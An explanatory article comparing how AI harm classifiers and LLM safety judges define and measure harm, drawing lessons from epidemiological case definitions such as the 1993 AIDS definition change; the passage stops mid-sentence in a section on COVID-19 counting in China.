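# Comparing AI harm classifiers that define harm differently, with lessons from epidemiological case definitions

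## Harm classifiers, harm taxonomies and case definitions

A harm classifier is an automated system that labels a text, image or conversation as harmful or not, and often identifies the kind of harm. Companies that run chatbots use harm classifiers to block dangerous requests and dangerous answers. Researchers also use them to score how safely a model behaves, or to estimate how much harmful material passes through a service. Each classifier uses a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories with rules for what belongs in each. Different developers write different taxonomies. If one classifier flags 4% of a set of conversations and another flags 7% of the same set, the second may have a wider definition of harm, or it may make more mistakes.

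Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, have faced the same difficulty for much longer. A count of measles or AIDS cases depends on the criteria for a case, which change over time and differ between places. Epidemiologists respond by classifying the same records under two sets of criteria, adjusting figures statistically and agreeing on common reporting rules. Each method has a possible counterpart for harm classifiers.

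### From input to verdict

Most current harm classifiers are language models. A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, is one trained for the task. A safety judge is a general language model that is prompted rather than specially trained to rate material for harm.

Llama Guard follows the usual sequence. Software first puts the user's prompt, and any answer from the chatbot, into a template that lists the hazard categories (Mozilla.ai, *Llama Guard*). The template includes an instruction to judge only the last message. In the format set out in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the first line of the model's output must read "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line lists the categories that the message violates.

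A language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Llama Guard 3 8B*, which covers an earlier version, describes how to use the probability for the first word of the output as a score for "unsafe". The operator then picks a threshold. A message with a score of 0.4 passes at a threshold of 0.5 but is flagged at 0.3. One classifier can therefore have many flag rates, so a published rate means little without the threshold.

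Other classifiers report their results differently. Mozilla.ai's *Taxonomy*, the vocabulary for a catalogue of such classifiers, includes single yes/no verdicts, separate scores for each category, one overall risk score, and ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Comparing a rating out of five with a yes/no verdict requires first choosing which ratings count as "yes".

Developers test a classifier by comparing its outputs with existing labels on a set of examples. These labels usually come from human annotators, who also followed some taxonomy. A classifier that applies its own taxonomy correctly will still lose points on examples that the annotators' taxonomy labels differently.

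### Two taxonomies for weapons

Google's *Model Page* lists four categories of harm for ShieldGemma: sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate, and harassment. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* lists fourteen for Llama Guard 4. Meta based the list on the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and added a category for the abuse of code-running tools.

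Both taxonomies cover weapons but set different boundaries. Google's ShieldGemma has a rule against content that harms the user or other people, whose examples include "accessing or building firearms and explosive devices". Llama Guard has no specific category for firearms; the nearest are Indiscriminate Weapons, Violent Crimes and Non-Violent Crimes. The table applies the wording of each list to three invented requests; the models themselves might classify them differently.

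| Request | ShieldGemma's rule | Llama Guard 4's categories |
|---|---|---|
| How to build a bomb for use against a crowd | Harmful: dangerous content | Harmful: Indiscriminate Weapons or Violent Crimes |
| Instructions for suicide | Harmful: dangerous content | Harmful: Suicide & Self-Harm |
| Which documents a buyer needs for a hunting rifle at a licensed shop | Harmful, on a literal reading | Safe |

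The two classifiers reach the same verdicts on the first two requests but put them in different categories, so they would report the same total and different breakdowns. Their verdicts differ on the rifle request. It concerns access to a firearm, which is one of Google's examples. Llama Guard's list does not cover it, because a lawful purchase is not a crime and a hunting rifle is not an indiscriminate weapon. Two annotators, each working from one list, could write opposite labels without either making a mistake. Even annotators who share Google's rule could disagree, since a lenient reader could object that a lawful purchase harms nobody.

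Away from weapons the gaps are wider. Llama Guard's list includes Intellectual Property and Elections, and ShieldGemma's four categories have no place for either.

A single developer's taxonomy can also change between versions. Meta listed eleven categories for Llama Guard 2 and fourteen for Llama Guard 3, which added Defamation, Elections and a category for code-running tools. The additions shifted some of the category codes. S5, for example, changed from Specialized Advice to Defamation, so a chart of S5 flags that spanned the upgrade would combine counts for two unrelated categories.

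### Case definitions

A case definition is the public health counterpart of a taxonomy's rule. It sets out the criteria that authorities use to decide whether a person counts as a case of a disease. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), its purpose is to let officials "classify and count cases consistently across reporting jurisdictions". The criteria may be clinical (signs and symptoms), laboratory (a positive test) or epidemiologic (contact with a known case). Some criteria only determine what is in scope. For example, under the 1990 US definitions in *Case Definitions for Public Health Surveillance* (Wharton, Chorba and colleagues), diphtheria of the throat is reportable but diphtheria of the skin is not.

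Many definitions also grade cases by the strength of the evidence. The usual grades are suspected, probable and confirmed, and measles has all three in CDC's *Case Definitions for Infectious Conditions Under Public Health Surveillance*, the 1997 revision:

- **Suspected:** any illness with fever and a rash.
- **Probable:** a rash for at least three days, a temperature of at least 38.3 °C, and a cough, runny nose or red eyes, with no informative test result and no link to a confirmed case.
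- **Confirmed:** a positive laboratory result, or the full clinical picture together with a link to a confirmed case.

A patient with a positive test is a confirmed case even if the rash lasted only two days.

The choice of grade, such as suspected or confirmed, can change a case total severalfold. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, WHO (2026) reported 906 suspected cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as of 29 May. There were 134 confirmed cases, including nine in Uganda. Grades and their definitions can also change. The Alabama Department of Public Health's *Measles / Rubeola* notes in the 2013 definition that CDC no longer accepts reports of suspected measles cases. Global.health (2026), which tracks the Ebola outbreak, warns that case definitions may vary between outbreaks.

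A case definition is a rule for counting cases, and its result can differ from a doctor's diagnosis. Wharton and colleagues give the example of an adolescent with two inflamed testicles, a known complication of mumps, who attends a school with a mumps outbreak. A doctor would diagnose mumps without a test, but the statistics exclude the patient unless a laboratory isolates the virus. For Lyme disease, the counting rule is looser than the diagnostic one. CDC accepts a single positive antibody blot as adequate for surveillance but still recommends a two-step test for diagnosis. Thousands of people must be able to apply a counting rule in the same way to whatever is in the file, whereas a doctor can ask more questions, order another test and weigh what the rule leaves out. CDC also advises officials not to wait for a case to meet the definition before they act against an outbreak, because the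 information needed for classification often arrives late.

Harm classifiers tend to use one rule for both diagnosis and surveillance. Blocking a message is like making a diagnosis, with consequences for one user. When a company adds up the flags for a report, it is doing surveillance. If an operator sets a low threshold to miss few dangerous requests, the same threshold will inflate the count.

### How the United States came to common definitions

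For most of the twentieth century, the United States had no uniform criteria for its national disease counts. State laws determine which diseases doctors and laboratories must report, and the lists differ. *Utilization of case definitions and laboratory reporting* (Sacks, 1985) describes a 1984 survey of the chief epidemiologists of every state, Puerto Rico and Washington, DC, all of whom responded. Definitions of reportable diseases, criteria for counting a case and sources of reports varied substantially. Only 54% of the jurisdictions required laboratories to report any notifiable condition. A difference between two states' counts could therefore reflect how common the disease was, how each state defined it or how thoroughly each state looked for cases.

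In October 1990, CDC and the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, which represents the state officials, published the first uniform case definitions. The council's members had approved them by a full vote, according to CDC. Wharton and colleagues said only that incidence in different areas "may be more meaningfully compared" as states adopted the definitions, and they expected to revise them as knowledge and tests improved.

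Getting a standard definition adopted is difficult. In a 2010 survey, only 31 of 105 countries reported using the definition of influenza-like illness that the World Health Organization (WHO) had recommended since 1999 (Fitzner, Qasmieh and colleagues, 2017, *Revision of clinical case definitions*).

### Measuring errors against a reference

Even people who share a definition apply it differently. Germany introduced national case definitions in 2001, and the next year its public health institute tested how health departments used them. Krause, Brodhun and colleagues wrote 68 case examples based on real reports and sent a selection to every local and state health department (*Reliability of case definitions for public health surveillance*, 2006). Staff at 396 local departments and all 16 state departments replied, as did epidemiologists at the institute, for a total of 7,870 classifications.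 Three epidemiologists decided the right answer for each example after seeing the replies. The main question was whether a department would pass the case on to the next level.

| | Reportable, by the panel | Not reportable, by the panel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant would report | 3,860 (true positives, TP) | 1,182 (false positives, FP) | 5,042 |
| Participant would not report | 431 (false negatives, FN) | 2,397 (true negatives, TN) | 2,828 |
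| Total | 4,291 | 3,579 | 7,870 |

The same table serves for a harm classifier, with "flagged" in place of "would report" and the annotators' labels in place of the panel. The standard measures all come from its four cells:

- **Sensitivity**, or recall, is the share of true cases found: TP / (TP + FN) = 3,860 / 4,291 = 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases correctly left alone: TN / (TN + FP) = 2,397 / 3,579 = 67%.
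- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are true cases: TP / (TP + FP) = 3,860 / 5,042 = 77%. Epidemiologists call it positive predictive value.
- **The F1 score** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.83.
- **Cohen's kappa** is agreement beyond chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = 0.58.

Kappa takes one more step to calculate than the other measures because it corrects for chance agreement. The participants and the panel agreed on 6,257 of the 7,870 classifications, or 79.5%. The participants would have reported 64.1% of the examples and the panel 54.5%. Two raters reporting at those rates would agree on 51.3% of examples by chance (0.641 × 0.545 for "report" plus 0.359 × 0.455 for "do not report"). Kappa is then (0.795 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513), or 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and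 0 is chance.

Sensitivity, specificity and precision treat one side of the comparison as the truth. Kappa and F1 stay the same if the two sides are swapped, so either can also compare two classifiers when nobody knows which is right. F1, the usual single score for a harm classifier, leaves out true negatives, so the German result would still be 0.83 if the participants had correctly held back twice as many cases. Krause and colleagues use "precision" differently, to mean the share of all decisions that were right (here 79.5%), which machine-learning researchers call accuracy.

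When participants in the German test had to choose the exact category of a case, and not only whether to report it, they matched the panel just 51.8% of the time. The odds of matching the panel on the clinical part of a case were about three times as high when the definition listed its criteria as a checklist as when it described the illness in running text. Vague wording leads to errors, and the ShieldGemma rule on firearms is also running text, with a few examples.

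### Three reasons for different figures

Two classifiers can report different figures because they define harm differently, because they make different errors, or because somebody tested them on different material. A short formula shows where each reason enters. Prevalence is the share of the material that meets the definition, and

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

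The first part is the true cases found, and the second is the false alarms.

Changing the definition of harm changes its prevalence, even when the material stays the same. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five safety policies. The share of images labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. These extremes are artificial, since the strictest policy treats any kiss as unsafe and the loosest permits nearly all expression. Two organisations with ordinary policies would differ less. But no classifier was involved in the labelling, so the range comes from the policies, apart from any annotator errors. Changing the definition also changes a classifier's sensitivity and specificity, because the definition determines which verdicts are errors. A model that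 followed the strictest policy perfectly would have no false alarms under that policy, but every image it flagged in this set would be a false alarm under the loosest one.

Two classifiers that share a definition of harm can still flag different shares of the same conversations because their error rates differ. Suppose 10% of the conversations are harmful. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 13.5% of them. A second classifier, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, flags 7.9%, perhaps only because its operator chose a higher threshold. A reader who saw only the two flag rates might well conclude that the first developer defined harm more broadly.

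The choice of test material affects precision and F1 the most. Test sets differ greatly in the share of their content that is harmful. For the image classifier ShieldGemma 2, Google's *ShieldGemma model card* gives a harmful share of 67% in the test set for dangerous content and 32% in the one for violence. The next table varies only the harmful share for an imaginary classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The last row represents a service where harm is rare.

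| Harmful share of the material | Flag rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 64% | 95% | 0.92 |
| 32% | 36% | 81% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 11% | 8% | 0.15 |

Sensitivity and specificity often change with the material being classified, although the table holds them constant. WHO's 1999 definition of influenza-like illness required a sudden fever above 38 °C and a cough or sore throat, with no other diagnosis. Fitzner and colleagues report that its specificity was between 60% and 90% in the main influenza seasons and fell as low as 0% when little influenza was circulating. The wording was the same all year, but the mix of other illnesses that could pass for influenza changed. A harm classifier faces a similar shift when it moves from a test set full of plainly innocent questions to one full of innocent questions about poisons and guns.

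A published flag rate depends on the classifier's definition of harm, its errors and the material it classified, and the rate alone is not enough to separate these influences. Running several classifiers on the same answers removes the differences in material, but the remaining disagreement still combines differences in definition with errors. To isolate the effect of a definition, epidemiologists use bridging studies, which classify the same records under two definitions.

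## Guard models and judges scoring the same answers

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran three guard models, each with its own taxonomy, on the same 6,920 answers. The answers came from five small open models responding to 346 harmful questions on subjects such as fraud, explosives and suicide. Each of the five answered every question four times: from memory, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with related articles that did not, and with random harmless articles. The guards were Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that checks for privacy violations, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

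### Similar totals, different answers

Overall, the three guards flagged fairly similar shares of the answers. The breakdown by subject is much less even.

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Suicide | 11.8% | 22.5% | 18.0% |
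| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |
| All answers | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma flagged almost no answers on fraud but twice as many on chemical weapons as Llama Guard did. These differences offset each other in the total.

Kappa, which measures agreement on individual answers beyond chance, was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that include ShieldGemma. Readers can estimate how many answers both guards in a pair flagged, and how many only one flagged, from the pair's kappa and each guard's flag rate.

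| Pair | Gap between flag rates | Flagged by both | Flagged by one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | 2.8 points | 9% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma and WildGuard | 2.7 points | 10% | 16% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard | 5.5 points | 12% | 10% |

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have flag rates less than three points apart, but they disagreed on about 950 of the 6,920 answers. An operator who replaced one with the other would see little change in the flag rate but would block a substantially different set of answers. Llama Guard and WildGuard agree more often, even though their flag rates differ more, because WildGuard flagged about six in seven of the answers that Llama Guard flagged, along with many others.

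The disagreement had less effect on comparisons between test conditions. By majority vote of the guards, all five models gave the most harmful answers when they had an article containing the answer, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser report that the trends were generally consistent across guards. A researcher can tolerate a good deal of disagreement between classifiers when testing whether a change made a model more or less safe, but not when estimating what share of its answers are harmful.

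### Six judges with the same criteria

One possible remedy is to give every classifier the same written criteria. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) did this with six general language models acting as safety judges. In one set, 300 requests asked for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as whether a named applicant should get a credit card. In a second set, 56 requests dealt with violence, self-harm and crime. GPT-4o-mini answered all of them, and each judge then decided, among other things, whether each answer was safe.

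On the English answers about violence, the judges' safety verdicts matched 92% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters) of 0.60. On regulated advice they matched 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, meaning agreement was no better than chance.

On regulated advice, the judge Gemma 3 agreed with another judge on 84.6% of the answers, averaged over its five partners and six languages, but its average kappa was only 0.02. For GPT-4o-mini, also a judge, average agreement was 84.7% and average kappa was 0.07.

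Two judges can have high agreement and a kappa near zero when nearly all their verdicts are the same. Suppose each judge labels 92% of answers safe, choosing them at random. Both will label 84.6% of the answers safe (0.92 × 0.92) and another 0.6% unsafe, so they will agree on about 85%. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which here accounts for all of the agreement, so kappa is zero. If each judge had labeled half of the answers safe, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

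Some researchers regard this as a fault in kappa. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), whose safety labels were also lopsided, recommends Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement for a yes/no verdict at one half however often the raters say yes. It would turn 85% agreement into 0.70 in every case. But the two judges who picked at random would also score about 0.70, so Randolph's kappa would hide the failure that Cohen's kappa detects. A low Cohen's kappa does not prove that the judges are careless, however, because a few disputed answers can determine the figure when unsafe verdicts are rare. Publishing the raw agreement, the kappa and each judge's flag rate would let a reader tell these situations apart.

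Gemma's average also includes an outlier, Claude Haiku 4.5, which matched the other judges on only 44.9% of the advice answers. If its agreement with Gemma was close to that, Gemma agreed with the remaining four judges about 95% of the time. Haiku called most of the advice unsafe because it held that a language model should not be giving advice in regulated fields. The shared criteria support this reading, since their examples of unsafe content include "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences". The other judges were given the same criteria but mostly answered "safe", so in practice the judges applied different definitions of harm.

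Some of the inconsistency has nothing to do with definitions or how they are interpreted. In one case, GPT-4o-mini predicted a person's credit score in a single sentence, with no explanation or disclaimer. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the English answer safe and its Hindi translation unsafe.

### Rewording the instructions, or changing the judge

A judge's verdicts can also depend on how its instructions are phrased. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of the instructions for a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All twelve defined a harmful answer as one that gives specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. In six versions the judge had to assess an answer claim by claim, and in the other six it had to assess the answer as a whole. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona, and Zhang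 worded each of the four resulting combinations in three ways. The judge then labelled six chatbots' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

The measured harm rate for one chatbot, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across versions of the instructions, a swing of 24.2 percentage points. The average swing across the six chatbots was 13.4 points. GPT-4.1 had a low harm rate under every version, and its rate varied by only 2.1 points. The persona and the claim-by-claim method changed the rate by two or three points on average, and most of the swing came from phrasing. DeepSeek scored 20.3% under instructions that began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% under instructions that began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

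Almost all of this instability was in copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test and whose harm rate changed by 39.6 points. No other category's rate changed by more than 5.4 points, and the rate for harassment did not change at all. The phrasing may have had so much influence on copyright because a definition built around actionable information gives a judge little guidance on a paraphrased passage from a book. The 24-point figure is therefore a poor guide to how much the harm rate would change in a test of, say, chemical weapons requests.

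Zhang also split the twelve versions among three judges and concluded that rewording produces about as much variation as changing the judge. The largest swing was 25.0 points with three judges, against 24.2 with one. However, Sonnet received the first two wordings of the claim-by-claim instructions, MiniMax M2 the first two wordings of the whole-answer instructions, and GLM-5 the third wording of everything. A difference between GLM-5 and Sonnet could therefore come from the judge or the wording, and the 25.0-point swing includes both effects.

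The single-judge results partly fix this problem, because Sonnet had already applied all twelve versions to the same answers. The last column shows the harm rates from Sonnet's judgments, averaged over the six chatbots, for the matching versions.

| Versions | Judge in the three-judge run | Harm rate from that judge | Harm rate from Sonnet on the same versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, wordings 1 and 2 | Sonnet | 7.9% | 7.8% |
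| Whole answer, wordings 1 and 2 | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| Wording 3 of each | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

On the same wordings, GLM-5 was about three points more lenient than Sonnet. It looks like the strictest of the three judges because its overall harm rate was nearly twice Sonnet's, but the third wording had raised that rate. The design made this effect of the wording look like a property of the judge. Changing the wording moved Sonnet's average by about nine points, compared with the difference of about three points between the two judges.

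Other evidence suggests that the judge usually matters more than that. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared prompts, rating scales and models on tasks that were not specific to safety. More detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 points, whereas switching models changed it by up to 56.1, and the choice of model was the largest source of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar result for AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. Some judges being stricter than others overall accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the ratings, and disagreement about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. An analyst can adjust the totals of a uniformly stricter judge, but that adjustment won't settle which answers are harmful.

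### A ranking of fourteen guards

Ranking guard models requires a single set of labels, and therefore one definition of harm for all of them. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) pooled 79,331 items from four datasets and ranked 14 guards by recall, the share of harmful items each found. They kept items in eight categories: violence, hate speech, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation. The categories are their own, though they place them under the safety heading of a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Alibaba's Qwen Guard came first with a recall of 84%, and Llama Guard 4 came twelfth with 33%.

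Most of the labels come from another classifier, Perspective API, an automated tool that rates comments for toxicity. The RealToxicityPrompts dataset supplies 85% of the items, including all of the safe ones, and Harsh and colleagues counted its items as unsafe if their Perspective toxicity score was above 0.5. A guard's rank therefore depends mainly on how closely its verdicts match Perspective's.

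Llama Guard's taxonomy has no category for profanity or harassment. The model found 12% of the profanity and 19% of the harassment, but 81% of the violence. It trails Qwen Guard by 51 points overall but by 17 on violence. Harsh and colleagues call low-recall guards like it dangerously conservative. That criticism is unfair for profanity, because letting a swear word pass is correct under Llama Guard's own taxonomy.

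Differences in taxonomy do not explain all of the results. They do not account for the 17 points on violence, and ShieldGemma found only 17% of the harassment even though it has a rule against it. GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model that reads a policy along with the material, came thirteenth even though it received policies written for the benchmark's categories. Either these models made many errors or Perspective's scores do not match the category names well. The benchmark has no second set of labels for those items to show which is true.

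The order also depends on how the benchmark converts verdicts and scores into yes or no:

- **Qwen Guard's third label.** The model can answer "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe would lower the model's recall from 84% to 47% and its rank from first to tenth.
- **The toxicity threshold.** Raising the cut-off for an unsafe label from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the unsafe share of the benchmark from 91% to 24%. Qwen Guard then drops from first to tenth on the F1 score, which also counts false alarms. The order at the top by recall stays the same, as Harsh and colleagues point out.
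- **The choice of recall.** A program that flagged everything would have a recall of 100% and top the table. With 55% of the items unsafe, its F1 would be 0.71, which is higher than that of eight of the 14 guards.

The ranking shows how well each guard, at its default settings, reproduces one set of labels. It is useful to an operator who wants to block insults and swearing, but much less useful to one buying a guard to catch requests about weapons, because the benchmark left out the items on weapons and terrorism.

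Hu's *Safety-Flag*, a smaller benchmark, handles the mismatch more carefully. It tested four guards on about 200 items from each of six datasets, split equally between harmful and harmless. It kept each dataset's own labels, reported results by dataset, and excluded a seventh dataset of moral judgements because these fall outside the stated scope of content-safety guards. ShieldGemma missed 50% of the harmful items, Llama Guard 3 missed 35% and WildGuard 11%. Hu links ShieldGemma's misses to its narrow policy. But WildGuard also wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless items, against 4% for ShieldGemma, so it may just flag more readily. Its training data also overlaps with one of the six datasets.

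### How much definitions explain

Differing definitions are easiest to identify as the cause of a disagreement when one taxonomy omits a harm entirely. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Llama Guard flagged 276 of the 1,600 answers about fraud, financial crime, property crime and cyberattacks, while ShieldGemma flagged 47. Llama Guard therefore flagged at least 229 that ShieldGemma did not, probably because ShieldGemma's four categories do not cover crimes of this kind. Those answers make up about a quarter of the roughly 950 on which the two guards disagreed.

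A larger part of the disagreement concerns harms that both taxonomies cover. Of the 2,400 answers about assault, murder, terrorism, chemical weapons, explosives and suicide, ShieldGemma flagged 680 and Llama Guard 344. At least 336 of the disputed answers, over a third, are in this group. Differences between the lists of categories cannot explain them. The cause may be finer wording within the categories, such as how much detail makes an answer dangerous, or the threshold, the training data or error. The published rates do not show which subjects the remaining 40% or so of the disputed answers cover. Both counts of disputed answers are minimums, and they describe one pair of guards on one set of questions.

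The level of detail a scorer requires before it rates an answer unsafe can greatly affect the results. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared five benchmarks whose harm categories all derive from the usage policies of major AI providers. Each benchmark has its own questions and its own scorer, meaning a judge model with its instructions and threshold. They collected answers from 13 models and had every scorer mark every answer. On the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, its own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer rated 12% of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer to a forbidden question as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer requires specific harmful details.

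The two scorers define an unsafe answer differently, but they also run on different models, the first old and small and the second much larger. Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the questions did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). This held for eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat the result as suggestive because their sample is small. They also say that their design does not separate the effects of the judge model, the instructions and the threshold.

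The benchmarks agreed much more on some harms than on others. The average correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.84 for fraud, 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, and 0.29 for privacy. Matching category names are therefore weak evidence of a shared definition, especially for harms that depend on context. The benchmarks also use different questions under the same heading, so here too the effect of the definitions can't be separated from the effect of the questions.

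To measure the effect of a definition, a study would have to give the same judge two definitions, keep the answers and the threshold fixed, and repeat the comparison with other judges. It would also need several wordings of each definition. DeepSeek's harm rate under Zhang's judge changed by as much as 20 points between wordings meant to be equivalent, so researchers who used only one wording of each definition could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of the definition.

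## AIDS in 1993 and COVID-19 in China: a definition changes while cases are counted

In January 1993 the United States widened its definition of AIDS, and reported cases more than doubled that year. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, destroys CD4 cells, the white blood cells that coordinate the immune response. Under the 1987 definition, a person with HIV counted as an AIDS case after developing one of 23 conditions, mostly infections and cancers that take hold when immunity fails, known as opportunistic illnesses.

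The new definition kept the 23 conditions and added tuberculosis of the lungs, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer. It also added a blood measurement, which had a far larger effect. Anyone with HIV now counted as a case, even without symptoms, if they had fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microlitre of blood or if CD4 cells made up less than 14% of their lymphocytes. Castro, Ward and colleagues explain in *1993 Revised Classification System for HIV Infection and Expanded Surveillance Case Definition* that doctors already used the CD4 count to guide treatment. Drugs were also delaying the illnesses the old definition depended on.

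### A jump that faded

Health departments reported 103,500 cases among adults and adolescents in 1993, up 111% from 49,016 in 1992. According to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults*, 55,432 of the 1993 reports relied on the new criteria, including 50,061 that relied on the CD4 measurement alone. Reports based on the old criteria fell by 2%, to 48,068.

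Castro and colleagues had forecast a rise of about 75% and expected it to shrink later. Many people's CD4 counts had been low for some time, and in the first year health departments could report all of these people along with the new cases. In 1993, 56% of reports concerned people with a diagnosis from an earlier year, compared with 42% in 1992. Excluding those people, cases rose 60%, from about 28,400 to 45,500. The quarterly figures in CDC's *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*, which include some late additions, show the backlog clearing.

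| Quarter | Cases reported in 1993 | Cases reported in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 36,208 | 20,682 |
| Second | 25,548 | 19,566 |
| Third | 25,509 | 21,924 |
| Fourth | 18,411 | 17,502 |

The 1994 level was still well above the 1992 average of about 12,300 cases a quarter. But most people with a low CD4 count later developed an illness on the old list, so the new definition largely counted the same people sooner. After a few years, about as many people met the new definition each year as would have met the old one. The mid-1998 edition of CDC's *HIV/AIDS Surveillance Report* estimates that the distortion had almost entirely disappeared by 1996.

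### Who the new cases were

The new definition also explains part, but not all, of the rise in women's share of reported cases, from 13.4% to 16.0%. Reported cases rose by 151% among women and 105% among men. Women already made up 15.1% of the 1993 cases reported under the old criteria, so about two-thirds of the increase in their share appears even without the new criteria. Reported cases among children also rose, by 24%, although the definition for children did not change. Nearly all of these children had caught the virus from their mothers.

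People with haemophilia had the largest percentage rise of any exposure group, 189%, even though new infections among them had been rare since 1985. CDC suggests that doctors tested them more often than other people, which would make them more likely to be counted under a definition based on a blood test.

Differences between states were larger still. In 1993, North Carolina reported 1,353 cases and Colorado reported 1,323. The new criteria accounted for 35% of cases in North Carolina and 71% in Colorado, leaving about 880 and 380 old-criteria cases. Nationally, the total was 2.15 times the number of old-criteria cases. An analyst who divided each state's total by 2.15 to estimate its old-criteria cases would get 628 and 614, and would miss that North Carolina had more than twice as many as Colorado.

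### Estimating the old series

The 48,068 old-criteria reports are a poor substitute for a count under the old definition. Before 1993, health departments recorded opportunistic illnesses quite completely because a case required one, according to *Improving the Representativeness of Behavioral and Clinical Surveillance for Persons with HIV*. Afterwards a low CD4 count was enough, and staff had less reason to look for an illness. The system also counts each person once, so somebody reported for a low CD4 count in 1993 who fell ill in 1994 did not add to the old-criteria reports for 1994. Those reports fell by about a quarter that year, to 36,400, while CDC expected the true number of illnesses to rise by around 3%.

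CDC's statisticians therefore estimated when the people reported for low CD4 counts would have had their first opportunistic illness diagnosed. The 1997 year-end edition of CDC's *HIV/AIDS Surveillance Report* sets out the procedure:

1. Sort the people reported on the CD4 measurement alone by the month of the test and the range of the count (0 to 29, 30 to 59 and so on).
2. For each range, use data from a separate study of patients with HIV to estimate the share who receive a diagnosis of opportunistic illness one month later, two months later and so on, allowing for deaths.
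3. Multiply the number of people in each group by the share for each later month.
4. For any given month, add up these expected diagnoses and the illnesses that health departments reported directly, correcting both for late reports.

In symbols,

estimated illnesses in month m = reported illnesses in month m + Σ N(r, s) × p(r, m − s),

where N(r, s) is the number of people whose count was in range r in month s, and p(r, k) is the share of such people who receive a diagnosis k months later. The sum runs over all ranges and all earlier months. If 1,000 people had counts in one range in January, and 3% of such people receive a diagnosis six months later, they add 30 cases to July.

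The median wait was 19 months. CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* used an early version of this method to estimate 60,000 illnesses in 1992 and 62,000 in 1993, an increase of 3% instead of 111%.

Even the 3% rise is uncertain. CDC had no data on how long people with the three added illnesses take to develop one from the old list, so the estimates count them from the date of the added illness. These people made up 4% of the 1992 estimate and 8% of the 1993 estimate. Without them, the estimates are about 57,600 and 57,000, a fall of 1%. The real change probably lies between a 3% rise and a 1% fall, since some of these people would have met the old definition soon afterwards. Other errors were smaller. Some people died before developing any opportunistic illness, and others already had one that nobody recorded. CDC's preliminary work suggested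 that correcting for both would raise the estimates by 2% for 1992 and 3% for 1993.

The method depended mainly on the assumption that people would keep falling ill at the same pace as the patients in the separate study. New combinations of HIV drugs made that assumption false in 1996. CDC had no data to model the drugs' growing effect, so it stopped the estimates at the end of that year, but by then the distortion they corrected had nearly disappeared.

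### Seven definitions in seven weeks

China's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its COVID-19 guideline between 15 January and 3 March 2020. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, estimated how the changes affected the count. They had no patient records to reclassify, only daily numbers of laboratory-confirmed cases by the date of first symptoms. Their model treats each daily number as a product:

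cases = new infections × share of infections counted under the current version.

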